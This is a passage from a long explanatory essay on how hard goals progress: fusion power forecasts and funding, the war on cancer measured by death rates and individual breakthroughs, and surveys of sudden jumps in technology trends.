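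Physicists have known about these problems for decades. But fully testing a wall or a tritium system requires a machine that makes plenty of neutrons for a long time, and nobody can build that machine until they have mastered the plasma. Each stage also takes years. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects about ten years of testing after that, which would put a commercial plant around mid-century.

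The last stage is reaching a competitive cost, and the cost fusion has to match has been falling. According to TechSpot, solar panels cost $6 per watt in 2000 and cost 12 cents now. Panels are only part of the cost of solar power, and they produce nothing at night, but a fusion plant that could have competed on cost in 2000 might not be able to today.

### How the dates moved

Homi Bhabha promised controlled fusion in 1955, and this almost immediately became a promise of electricity. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported that year that he expected useful electric power by 1975 and thought this was conservative. When asked at the next Geneva conference how long it would now take, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

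In January 1958 British physicists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine, had probably achieved fusion in a hot plasma. John Cockcroft, who ran the laboratory, told reporters he was 90% certain. The evidence was the neutrons coming out of the machine. Later measurements showed that a few fast particles had produced them, and the laboratory withdrew the claim within months. According to Wurzel and Hsu's figures, ZETA reached a temperature of 0.09 keV, or about a million degrees, and its triple product was about three million times too small for ignition.

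The later forecasts concern different stages, so the table gives the stage as well as the date:

| Made in | Forecaster | What was promised | Promised date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha, as TIME reported him | Useful electric power | 1975 | 20 |
| 1976 | US government planners | A demonstration reactor | 1998, within a range of 1993 to 2005 | 22 |
| 1990 | US government planners | A demonstration plant | About 2025 | 35 |
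| 2026 | Cowley | A commercial plant | Around 2050 | About 24 |
| 2026 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Power to the grid | Early 2030s | About 5 |
| 2026 | Helion | Electricity for Microsoft | 2028 | 2 |

The public forecasters have kept fusion twenty to thirty-five years away for seven decades. ITER's slipping dates fit the same pattern.

Two companies promise far shorter waits. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a prototype called SPARC. Shankland wrote on the company's blog in August 2026 that SPARC would start operating "in coming months" (*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). Its designers predict a gain above 10. Wurzel and Hsu expect results from SPARC in 2027 and note that the date has slipped since 2022. The company then plans ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, which *Commonwealth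 Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) lists for the early 2030s.

Helion says its 2028 date reflects its work on seven prototypes. To meet that date, the company would have to achieve breakeven, wall-plug gain and sustained operation in about two years. As of June 2026, no private company had reached even breakeven (Stanciuc, 2026, *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*).

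These are companies' claims about their own products, but investors can hold the companies to account sooner than voters could hold Bhabha, because a target two years away can soon be checked.

### Did fusion recede in years but not in effort?

Fusion researchers respond to jokes about their forecasts by saying that they promised fusion after a certain amount of work, which governments never paid for. On this view, the dates slipped even though the difficulty threshold, the total effort the problem needs, did not change.

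Their best evidence is ERDA's *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976). ERDA, the US energy research agency of the time, put the cost of reaching a demonstration reactor at about $15 billion from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars. The date would depend on funding and technical progress. The planners worked out several funding paths, with demonstration dates from 1993 to 2005, and detailed the one that led to 1998. They warned that if support was low enough, a practical fusion system might never be built.

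The US fusion programme received much less money than planned. The plan required $15 billion, or $750 million a year if spread evenly from 1978 to 1998. In 1990 dollars, ERDA's estimate for the whole programme was $36 billion. By 1990, eight years before the target date, the country had spent about $11 billion in the same dollars since the programme began, less than a third of the estimate. In 1996 Congress cut the yearly budget by about a third, to around $240 million, which after inflation was roughly a sixth of what the plan required.

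The failure to build a demonstration reactor by 1998 does little to refute the planners, because their forecast was conditional and the condition wasn't met. Someone with an effort-based prior should count the money and work put into fusion, and the United States had never come close to the amount the planners predicted would be needed.

Nobody ever tested the $15 billion estimate either. An agency that wanted funding had drawn up the plan, and its planners had to guess at physics they didn't yet understand. In 1982, six years after the plan, German physicists discovered that a tokamak plasma can suddenly become less turbulent and hold its heat much better if it is heated strongly enough. The planners couldn't have counted on this lucky discovery, known as high-confinement mode. Researchers struggled for decades to predict how much heating it requires. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old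 Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that a Swiss team now has a model that predicts this reliably.

The projects that governments did fund give some idea of how good the estimates were. Princeton physicists built TFTR to reach about breakeven, a gain of 1, and it reached 0.28. Livermore finished the National Ignition Facility in 2009 and planned to ignite fuel by 2012, but took ten years longer. It had the laser it asked for, so a shortage of money explains at most a small part of the delay. John Nuckolls's estimate of the laser energy needed was too low by a factor of 2,000, which is an even clearer case of a goal receding in the effort it requires.

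Whether fusion has been underfunded depends partly on whose spending is counted. ERDA estimated that one country would need $15 billion in 1978 dollars to reach a demonstration reactor, which is about $60 billion to $75 billion today, depending on the price index. Private investors have put in more than $13 billion, and ITER's cost has passed €20 billion. Including several decades of American, European and Japanese public programmes, the world has probably spent more than ERDA's estimate, and it has no demonstration reactor. Much of that money duplicated work or went on ITER's delays, so a single well-run programme might have done better.

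Low funding probably explains much of the delay in the United States, especially after the mid-1980s. But the estimated amount of work needed to achieve fusion power has also grown, and it seems unlikely that the full $15 billion would have produced a working reactor in 1998.

Fusion companies are now raising money faster. TechSpot reports that they raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025, and that their number has doubled in five years to more than 50. Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30% of all the capital the industry has attracted.

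### Stronger magnets

The investors are betting partly on a new kind of magnet, made from high-temperature superconductors. A tokamak's magnets work best if they are superconducting, meaning they carry current without resistance. The conventional superconductors in ITER's magnets lose this property if the magnetic field gets too strong. High-temperature superconductors can withstand much stronger fields. Physicists discovered them in 1986, but manufacturers took decades to turn the brittle material into long, reliable tape.

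Doubling the strength of the magnetic field can give sixteen times the fusion power from the same volume. The pressure a field can hold grows with the square of its strength, and at a given temperature, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the square of the pressure.

SPARC's designers plan a field of 12.2 tesla, compared with ITER's 5.3. At the same temperature as ITER, they expect four times the density and so about sixteen times the power per cubic metre. This is why a machine the size of existing mid-sized tokamaks might match ITER's gain.

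Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested its first large magnet of this kind in 2021 and a second type in 2024. By August 2026 it had tested 13 of SPARC's main production magnets, and Shankland quotes one of its engineers as saying they all perform about the same. The company's chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, recalls that outside experts' only worry about SPARC's chances of breakeven was whether anyone could build the magnets. Sorbom is not a neutral source, but the company has shown that the magnets can be built.

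If SPARC works, the long gap in tokamak records will look a lot like a tool-gated problem. Fusion researchers in 1990 could have built a machine like ITER with enough money, but they couldn't have bought SPARC's magnets at any price. The 1976 planners didn't know the superconductors in those magnets existed. Their $15 billion would have paid for larger, more expensive machines, which might have worked but would have had more trouble competing on cost.

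Better magnets mainly help with confinement, though. They don't help breed tritium, and they make the materials problem worse, because a smaller machine with the same power sends its neutrons and heat through a smaller wall. SPARC won't breed its own tritium or generate electricity. The company plans to do both for the first time in ARC, which it has promised to connect to the grid in the early 2030s.

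## Is the war on cancer a goal that recedes or many goals met one by one?

The goal that politicians announced, an end to cancer, has receded, but researchers have met several smaller goals, some within a few years. Most of these successes barely show in the national death rate. Cancer is a group of diseases in which cells grow out of control and spread, so doctors can learn to cure or prevent one while another stays as deadly as ever. Fusion power, by contrast, is a single goal with several stages, and nobody gets electricity from it until engineers have completed them all.

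### What the officials promised

In December 1969 campaigners asked President Nixon in a full-page newspaper advertisement why the country shouldn't try to conquer cancer by its 200th birthday, in 1976. When Nixon signed the National Cancer Act two years later, he promised money but set no date. The National Cancer Institute quotes him as saying that Congress was "totally committed to provide the funds that are necessary, whatever is necessary". He also hoped people would look back on the signing as the most significant action of his administration, according to the transcript in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK leaders attended President Nixon's signing ceremony for the National Cancer Act*.

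The first official date came in the 1980s, when the National Cancer Institute committed to halving the 1980 cancer death rate by 2000 (*NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000*, in the trade newsletter The Cancer Letter). According to an account from the Association of Community Cancer Centers, half of the reduction was to come from prevention and screening and half from treatment. The planners relied heavily on diet, which they linked to about 35% of cancer deaths, and wanted Americans to eat less fat.

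Like the fusion planners of 1976, the institute estimated the budget it would need, which was around $2 billion a year by 1990, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Will Need $2 Billion a Year by 1990* (1985). It got about $1.6 billion. The cancer death rate kept rising until 1991 and then fell by less than 1% a year for the rest of the decade, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*. A budget one-fifth short can hardly explain why the country achieved so little of the planned reduction.

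The later goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015 went much further. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003) reports that von Eschenbach called it a "challenge goal" when he announced it in February 2003. The announcement surprised his advisers, and when they questioned him in June, he replied, "We do not believe that it's an unrealistic expectation" (The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015*, 2003).

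The case for the 2015 goal rested on a prediction that progress would speed up. CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose* concedes that the goal might look "irrational and impossible", but attributes the doubts partly to people judging the future by the slow progress of the twentieth century. Von Eschenbach spoke of an "exponential" rate of progress, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Cancels Von Eschenbach Farewell Party*. The sudden change he was in effect forecasting didn't come, and nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

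Officials did better with modest targets. The government also aimed to cut the cancer death rate to 130 per 100,000 by 2000, using an older method of age adjustment that gives lower figures, and the country reached that rate in 1995. For 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services aimed for a 21% fall, from 200.8 deaths per 100,000 in 1999 to 158.6. Calculating back from the 2023 rate at the recent pace of decline suggests that the country reached that figure around 2015, five years late. As the death rate gradually fell, the country met some cancer targets early, met one late and missed others completely.

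### "A qualified failure"

John Bailar, a Harvard biostatistician, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa immediately doubted the halving target. Their 1986 article, *Progress Against Cancer?*, concluded that 35 years of effort focused largely on better treatment "must be judged a qualified failure", and recommended moving research money towards prevention.

Some colleagues had told Bailar and Smith to leave out lung cancer, since smoking had caused its rise and cancer doctors couldn't be blamed for it. Leaving it out turned an 8% rise in the overall cancer death rate since 1950 into a 13% fall. But deaths from some other cancers had fallen for reasons that had little to do with treatment. Stomach cancer had become rarer, possibly through better diets and food storage, and screening had reduced deaths from cervical cancer. With those cancers also left out, the rate fell only slightly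 between 1950 and 1980, from 130.1 to 128.9 per 100,000.

The article drew many angry letters. Vincent DeVita, then director of the National Cancer Institute, and David Korn of Stanford argued that deaths in 1982 reflected the diagnosis and treatment of a decade earlier, before the new money could have had much effect. Ezra Greenspan, a New York cancer doctor, complained that doctors had begun giving drugs after breast cancer surgery in the mid-1970s, but that the practice had become common only in the 1980s and many patients still weren't getting it.

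Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, found that between 1950 and 1980 the cancer death rate fell by 31% among people aged 30 to 34 but rose by 21% among those aged 65 to 69. They thought some of the rise came from doctors identifying the cause of death more accurately.

Bailar and Smith replied that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis, so better treatment should already have shown up in death rates. They also pointed out that percentages make the gains among the young look larger than they were. The 31% fall meant about 8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, while the 21% rise meant 125 more.

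Eleven years later Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, brought the figures up to date:

| Year | Cancer deaths per 100,000, adjusted to the 1990 population |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 189.6 |
| 1991 | 203.0 |
| 1994 | 200.9 |

The cancer death rate had begun to fall, but it was still 6% higher than before the National Cancer Act. Bailar and Gornik saw "little reason to change" the 1986 verdict. They accepted that treatment had greatly improved the outlook for children, whose death rates from the main childhood cancers had halved since the 1970s. But children under 15 accounted for 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993, so preventing all of those deaths would have lowered the total by only about 0.3%.

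Bailar and Gornik expected the death rate to keep falling, mainly because people were smoking less. They were sceptical of hopes for drugs based on molecular biology, which reminded them of earlier excitement about chemotherapy, tumour viruses and the immune system. They also admitted that research on prevention might be just as disappointing.

### The record since 1991

The death rate has now fallen every decade since the peak. *Cancer statistics, 2026* gives 141.4 deaths per 100,000 for 2023, 34% below 1991. (The figures use a different standard population from Bailar and Gornik's, so they can't be compared directly with the table.) The drop was much larger for some of the biggest killers:

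| Cancer | Fall in the US death rate by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Lung, men | 62% since 1990 |
| Lung, women | 38% since 2002 |
| Colon and rectum, men | 55% since 1980 |
| Colon and rectum, women | 60% since 1969 |
| Prostate | 53% since 1993 |
| Breast, women | 44% since 1989 |

More recent data suggest that the decline in lung cancer has continued. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* finds that the death rate from the disease among men fell by 4.4% a year between 2012 and 2024, more than twice as fast as the rate for heart disease caused by blocked arteries.

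Deaths from womb cancer, however, have been rising for 26 years, and the death rate for pancreatic cancer rose slowly from the mid-1990s before levelling off recently. The total number of cancer deaths is still growing because the population is getting larger and older. There were 4,981 more deaths in 2023 than in 2022, although the death rate fell by 1.5%.

The American Cancer Society estimates that 4.8 million cancer deaths have been averted since death rates peaked, in 1990 for men and 1991 for women. Its statisticians applied each age group's death rate in the peak year to the population of every later year, then subtracted the deaths that actually happened. About 3.3 million of the averted deaths were among men, whose death rate had peaked higher and fell faster.

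This method assumes that death rates would otherwise have stayed at their peak. If smoking had remained as common as it was in the 1960s, the rates might have kept rising, and the true number of deaths averted would be higher. The method also counts deaths averted for any reason, so the 4.8 million does not measure what the war on cancer achieved.

### Why survival can rise without saving lives

Five-year survival figures look more encouraging, but they can rise even if no one lives longer. The standard measure is relative survival, which compares patients with similar people in the general population. It rose from 49% in the mid-1970s to 63% in the mid-1990s and 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021.

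Suppose a man is diagnosed with cancer at 67, when his tumour causes symptoms, and dies of it at 70. He counts as a death within five years of diagnosis. If a scan had found the same tumour at 64 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but the three years of earlier diagnosis, which doctors call lead time, would have made him a five-year survivor.

Screening also adds harmless growths to the count of cancers, as Bailar and Smith warned, which doctors call overdiagnosis. If 100 patients have dangerous cancers and half die within five years, survival is 50%. If a new test then finds harmless growths in another 50 people, all of whom live, survival rises to 100 out of 150, or 67%, although the same 50 people have died.

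Something like this happened with prostate cancer. Bailar and Gornik note that reported cases per 100,000 people doubled between 1974 and 1990 as a blood test came into use, with no visible effect on deaths. Five-year survival rose from 68% in the mid-1970s to 97% in the mid-1990s, before most of the large fall in the death rate. The American Cancer Society credits that fall to both the blood test and better treatment, so early detection probably saved some lives.

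Pancreatic cancer is a more recent example. Its five-year survival has tripled since the mid-1990s, from 4% to 13%, partly because scans now pick up more of a slow-growing type. That type rose from 4% of cases to 10%, and its survival rate is 72%, compared with only 8% for the common type. On those figures, the slow-growing type accounts for roughly half of all survivors.

This is why Bailar insisted on death rates, and the American Cancer Society, which publishes the survival figures, now agrees. Its *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) calls death rates the best measure of progress because changes in detection affect them less.

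Survival figures are still useful when researchers compare patients whose cancer had spread equally far at diagnosis. For cancers that had already reached distant parts of the body, five-year survival doubled from 17% to 35% between the mid-1990s and 2015–2021. Better scans can distort this comparison too, but they seem unlikely to account for a doubling.

### Smoking, screening and treatment

To find out what caused the decline, researchers build models of how many people would have died without each improvement. In 2024 Katrina Goddard of the National Cancer Institute and her colleagues published estimates for five cancers. They calculated that prevention, screening and treatment together averted 5.94 million American deaths between 1975 and 2020:

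| Cancer | Deaths averted | Where the credit goes |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking 98%, treatment 2% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | Treatment 75%, screening 25% |
| Colon and rectum | 0.94 million | Screening 79%, treatment 21% |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | Screening 56%, treatment 44% |
| Cervix | 0.16 million | Screening 100% |

This total is higher than the American Cancer Society's, even though it covers fewer cancers, because it starts earlier and the model projects that lung cancer deaths would have kept rising if nobody had quit smoking. Prevention and screening account for about 80% of the total and treatment for about 20%.

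Some of the credit for screening belongs to treatment, because finding a breast tumour early helps only if surgeons can remove it. The five cancers also leave out leukaemia and lymphoma, where much of the progress has come from treatment.

Even so, the estimates mostly support Bailar. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and this did more to reduce cancer deaths than all treatments combined. Smoking still causes about 183,000 cancer deaths a year. Measuring effort against cancer by the budget for treatment research would miss the most important cause of the decline in deaths, much as counting only the prediction groups would miss most of the work behind AlphaFold.

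However, Bailar and his co-authors were wrong about breast cancer. In 1993, the last year of Bailar and Gornik's breast cancer data, the death rate for women aged 55 and over was still about 10% above its 1970 level. It has since fallen a long way, mostly because of treatment. Greenspan's complaint about the slow spread of drug treatment now looks justified.

Prevention has also had disappointments. Planners in the 1980s hoped for large gains from eating less fat, but in 2006 a trial of nearly 49,000 older American women found that a low-fat diet didn't significantly reduce breast or bowel cancer over about eight years. The American Cancer Society now thinks at least 40% of new cases could in principle be avoided. Smoking accounts for 19% of cases, excess weight for 8% and alcohol for 5%. People know about these risks, and getting them to change is a different kind of problem from finding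 a cure.

Lung cancer screening shows that a new tool can make a failed idea work. In the trials that Bailar and Smith described, screening found more tumours at earlier stages and survival after diagnosis improved, but about as many people died. Low-dose CT scans give a far more detailed picture than the older X-rays, and they reduce the odds of dying from lung cancer by 16% to 24% among people at high risk. Only 18% of eligible people were screened this way in 2022.

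### Sudden gains against single cancers

National averages hide some very large improvements. These are the changes in five-year survival for a few cancers:

| Cancer | Earlier five-year survival | Diagnosed 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood leukaemia | 50% (mid-1970s) | 89% |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | 22% (mid-1970s) | 70% |
| Myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow | 32% (mid-1990s) | 62% |
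| Melanoma that has spread to distant organs | 16% (mid-1990s) | 35% |
| Lung cancer that has spread to distant organs | 2% (mid-1990s) | 10% |

Childhood leukaemia was the first big success. In 1948 Sidney Farber, a Boston pathologist, reported that a drug called aminopterin had brought improvement in ten of sixteen children, but the disease always came back. Other drugs followed, with the same result. In the 1960s Donald Pinkel's team at St. Jude hospital in Memphis combined several of these drugs and also treated the brain and spinal fluid, where leukaemia cells had been surviving out of the drugs' reach. By the end of the decade the team was curing about half of its patients, compared with almost none at the start.

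That jump came from a new way to use drugs that doctors mostly already had. The climb from 50% to 89% since then has been gradual, as one trial after another adjusted the doses and combinations. Teenagers have gained even more, from 24% to 78%. But the treatment can also harm patients. In one long-running study, nearly one in six survivors of childhood cancer had had a major heart or circulation problem by age 50.

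Chronic myeloid leukaemia is a better example of a tool-gated problem. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in patients' blood cells. Over the next thirty years biologists worked out that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, fusing two genes, and that the fused gene made an enzyme that constantly signalled the cell to divide. Chemists could then look for a molecule that blocked the enzyme.

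They found imatinib. In the first study, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. In a larger trial, the abnormal chromosome was undetectable after 18 months in 76% of patients on imatinib and 15% of those on the older treatment. American regulators approved the drug in 2001. Of the patients who started on it in the larger trial, 89% were alive after five years. Most patients can now expect to live almost as long as other people.

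Treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia changed within about three years, after four decades of preparation. Imatinib worked so well partly because this leukaemia depends on a single fault. Most common cancers have several, which differ from patient to patient. Chronic myeloid leukaemia makes up less than 0.5% of new American cancer cases, so a near-cure for it hardly affects the overall toll of cancer.

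Checkpoint inhibitors treat cancer in another way, by blocking molecular brakes on immune cells. These brakes stop the cells from damaging healthy tissue, but tumours exploit them to protect themselves. The first checkpoint inhibitor, ipilimumab, extended the typical survival of patients with advanced melanoma from 6.4 months to 10.1 in a trial published in 2010. In a later trial of 945 patients, 43% of those who received ipilimumab with a second checkpoint inhibitor were alive after ten years, compared with 19% of those who received ipilimumab alone.

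This success is visible in national statistics. The American death rate from melanoma was flat for 25 years up to 2013, then fell by almost 6% a year until 2017, a total drop of about 22% in four years. At its recent pace, the overall cancer death rate takes sixteen years to fall that far. After 2017 the decline in melanoma deaths slowed to 1.2% a year, presumably because most patients who could benefit were already getting the drugs.

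In the Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026* (2026), Antoni Ribas, a cancer doctor in Los Angeles, credits checkpoint inhibitors for the rise in melanoma survival. The institute is a charity that funds this kind of research, and drugs that block a common melanoma mutation arrived at about the same time, so checkpoint inhibitors probably deserve most of the credit but not all of it.

Melanoma causes only 1.4% of American cancer deaths. The overall cancer death rate has fallen by 1.5% a year since 2001 with no detectable change of pace, because many separate thresholds were passed at different times and their combined effect is a smooth decline.

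Cervical cancer may be the first cancer that a vaccine nearly eliminates. In the early 1980s the virologist Harald zur Hausen found types of human papillomavirus (HPV) in cervical tumours, and the first HPV vaccine came out in 2006. In a study of 1.7 million Swedish girls and women, those vaccinated before 17 had 88% less cervical cancer than those who were never vaccinated.

In the United States the remaining obstacle is getting people vaccinated. In 2023, 38% of teenagers in Mississippi were up to date, the lowest share of any state, compared with 84% in Rhode Island, the highest. The states with the most cervical cancer have the lowest coverage, and the rate among American women as a whole has stopped falling over the past decade. Researchers solved the scientific problem quickly once they knew the cause, but the goal of eliminating the disease could still recede.

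KRAS took the longest. Researchers identified this gene as a cause of human cancer in 1982. Mutations in it drive most pancreatic cancers and many lung and bowel cancers. The protein it makes is small and smooth, with few places for a drug to attach. Every attempt to block it failed for three decades, and many chemists called it undruggable.

In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory in San Francisco found a hidden pocket beside one mutation and showed that a molecule could bind there. Regulators approved the first drug based on this discovery, sotorasib, in 2021. It shrank tumours substantially in 37% of 124 lung cancer patients whose earlier treatment had stopped working.

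An effort-based prior would have been misleading here, because by 2012 the long record of failure suggested that the next year's work had little chance of success. The amount of effort spent could not have revealed the pocket. But patients benefited much less suddenly than the chemistry advanced. In a comparison with ordinary chemotherapy, sotorasib held the disease back for a median of 5.6 months instead of 4.5, and patients didn't live any longer.

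Newer drugs target more of the mutations. One, daraxonrasib, reached the clinic for pancreatic cancer in 2026, according to a headline in The Cancer Letter. Pancreatic cancer will kill an estimated 53,000 Americans this year, more than six times as many as melanoma, so a drug that worked as well against it as checkpoint inhibitors did against melanoma would reduce total cancer deaths by much more.

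### Has cancer research become less productive?

If successes keep coming, it matters how much work each one takes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure this for several fields, including cancer. They estimated how many years of life improvements in survival saved each year, and divided by the amount of research:

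research productivity = years of life saved / number of publications

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life saved with the number of cancer papers published, counting all papers in one calculation and only clinical trials in another. In 1985, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. For breast cancer, it fell from about sixteen years to less than one.

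By these numbers, returns seem to diminish steeply, but the result depends on the starting year and on how research is measured. Productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so the authors suggest that ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder. Between 1975 and 2006, the number of trials grew about fourteenfold, while the number of papers grew three and a half times. Over the whole period, productivity fell by a factor of nearly five measured by trials, but only by about 1.2 measured by all papers. Researchers may simply have started to run more trials for each new treatment.

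Bloom and his co-authors calculated the years of life saved from five-year survival, so earlier diagnosis can inflate their results. Their method also leaves out people who avoided cancer by not smoking, who account for most of the gains in the United States. And it compares each year's research with survival at about the same time, although imatinib depended on a discovery made in 1960.

The next success could still be large, even though the average has fallen. The series stops in 2006, before doctors had checkpoint inhibitors or any drug against KRAS. *Cancer statistics, 2026* cites an estimate that better survival among patients diagnosed at the same stage led to nearly 174,000 fewer deaths between 2010 and 2019.

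## How often do hard goals fall suddenly?

The five goals described so far are too few and too famous to show how often hard goals are reached suddenly. Estimating that requires counting cases from a list, ideally one compiled without regard to how each goal turned out. Researchers have tried this for technologies, scientific goals and mathematical conjectures. The lists of conjectures are the most useful because they include the failures.

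### Ten jumps of more than a century

The largest survey of technologies is by AI Impacts, and it is the source of the jumps in airspeed and Atlantic crossings described earlier. AI Impacts collected records for 37 or 38 trends (Grace gives both numbers), such as the height of the tallest building, the land speed record and the rating of the best chess program. It treated each earlier trend as either a straight line or an exponential curve. It called a jump large if it equaled at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke it.

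Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of more than ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps:

| Year | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
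| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of crossing, for weapons | About 500 |
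| 1987 | The superconductor YBCO | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons can be compared with earlier explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised this figure from around 0.5 to 2, doubling it about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings. At the old pace, those would have taken some 5,500 years, roughly in line with AI Impacts' figure.

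But someone who expected explosives to improve in equal steps, rather than by doubling, would have put the jump at three million years of progress. The jump is enormous either way, but the exact number of years means little.

Grace suggests several reasons this jump was so large. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so a much smaller bomb wouldn't have worked. The United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives before. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

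YBCO is a superconducting ceramic made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. Every superconductor works only below a certain temperature. Mercury, the first one found, had to be cooled to within 4.2 degrees of absolute zero. After that discovery in 1911, physicists raised the record by about 0.4 degrees a year. In 1957 a successful theory of superconductivity seemed to rule out superconductors that work more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero.

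In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. This surprised theorists, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend, a rise of 0.41 kelvin a year. A year later, another ceramic, YBCO, superconducted at over 90 kelvin. At the trend rate, that jump of about 57 kelvin would have taken 140 years. By 1988 similar materials had raised the record to about 125 kelvin.

The magnets for the fusion machine SPARC use materials from the same family, and its builders tested their first large one 34 years after the jump. So a laboratory record can improve suddenly, decades before engineers can make much use of the advance.

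Progress also sped up after YBCO, with the record rising by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. This seems to be common. Grace counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who has just seen a jump should expect fast progress to continue.

The Pyramid of Djoser also marked the start of faster progress. Builders had taken seven thousand years to get from five metres to thirteen. The pyramid stood 62.5 metres tall, and within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5. But nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

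Some of the ten jumps had little to do with solving a hard problem. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells 25 miles high, when the earlier record was about one mile. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but it was inaccurate and wore out its barrels, so an army would want one only to frighten people. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and ran at a loss for years. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and measured against that trend, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

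The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Jumps were much more common in features such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire than in measures closer to the activity's purpose. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in chess programs, particle accelerators or the capacity of Atlantic cables. Penicillin didn't produce one in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly.

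By the same measure, AlphaFold 2's improvement on the hardest proteins was a moderate jump, worth about thirty years of progress at the pace before 2016. But the size of a jump is a poor guide to its importance. Mayer's result on maps with up to 95 regions, worth 186 years, would rank above YBCO, although it added almost nothing once Appel and Haken had proved the four-color theorem for all maps.

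On average, large, robust jumps made up 14% of the progress in a trend. The rest came in smaller steps, or in jumps that the researchers couldn't clearly separate from the trend.

### Starting from an ordinary list

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 technologies it studied (32%), but that share doesn't apply to technologies in general because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. Its researchers thought of inventions that seemed abrupt, searched for others and offered rewards for suggestions.

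Suppose there are 1,000 trends and 20 of them contain a large jump. If people nominate 12 of those 20 along with 26 smooth ones, 32% of the trends in the survey will contain jumps, although the true share is 2%. AI Impacts acknowledges this bias and describes its figures as something like an upper bound. The bound isn't strict, because the researchers covered some trends for only a short period and may have missed earlier jumps.

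The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors weren't thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had been abrupt. He decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

These judgements are much looser than AI Impacts' measurements. For example, Sempere counted flight as a jump because the Wrights advanced so much faster than anyone before them, even though their own flights improved fairly smoothly. He guessed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would prove large and robust if someone collected the data. That would be 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%.

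A small overlap between the two lists gives his guess some support. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the 12 technologies for which Sempere suspected a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. If the same share held for all 12, about five would have such jumps, or 10% of his list. But seven is a very small sample, and AI Impacts had picked those cases because they looked promising.

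Sempere also calculated that the jumps took an average of 88 years to arrive, leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later. He estimated that a technology has about a 10% chance of ever having a large, robust jump, and that those that do have one have about a 1% chance of it each year. Multiplying the two gives a technology a 0.1% chance per year when nothing else is known about it.

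AI Impacts also estimated about 0.1% a year for each trend. The match is partly luck, because AI Impacts' average includes thousands of years of ancient building during which hardly anything changed.

So a large, sudden jump is unusual for a technology picked from a list, but it does happen. Sempere's list has its own bias, however, because a history of technology consists mostly of things that worked.

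### Research goals that succeeded

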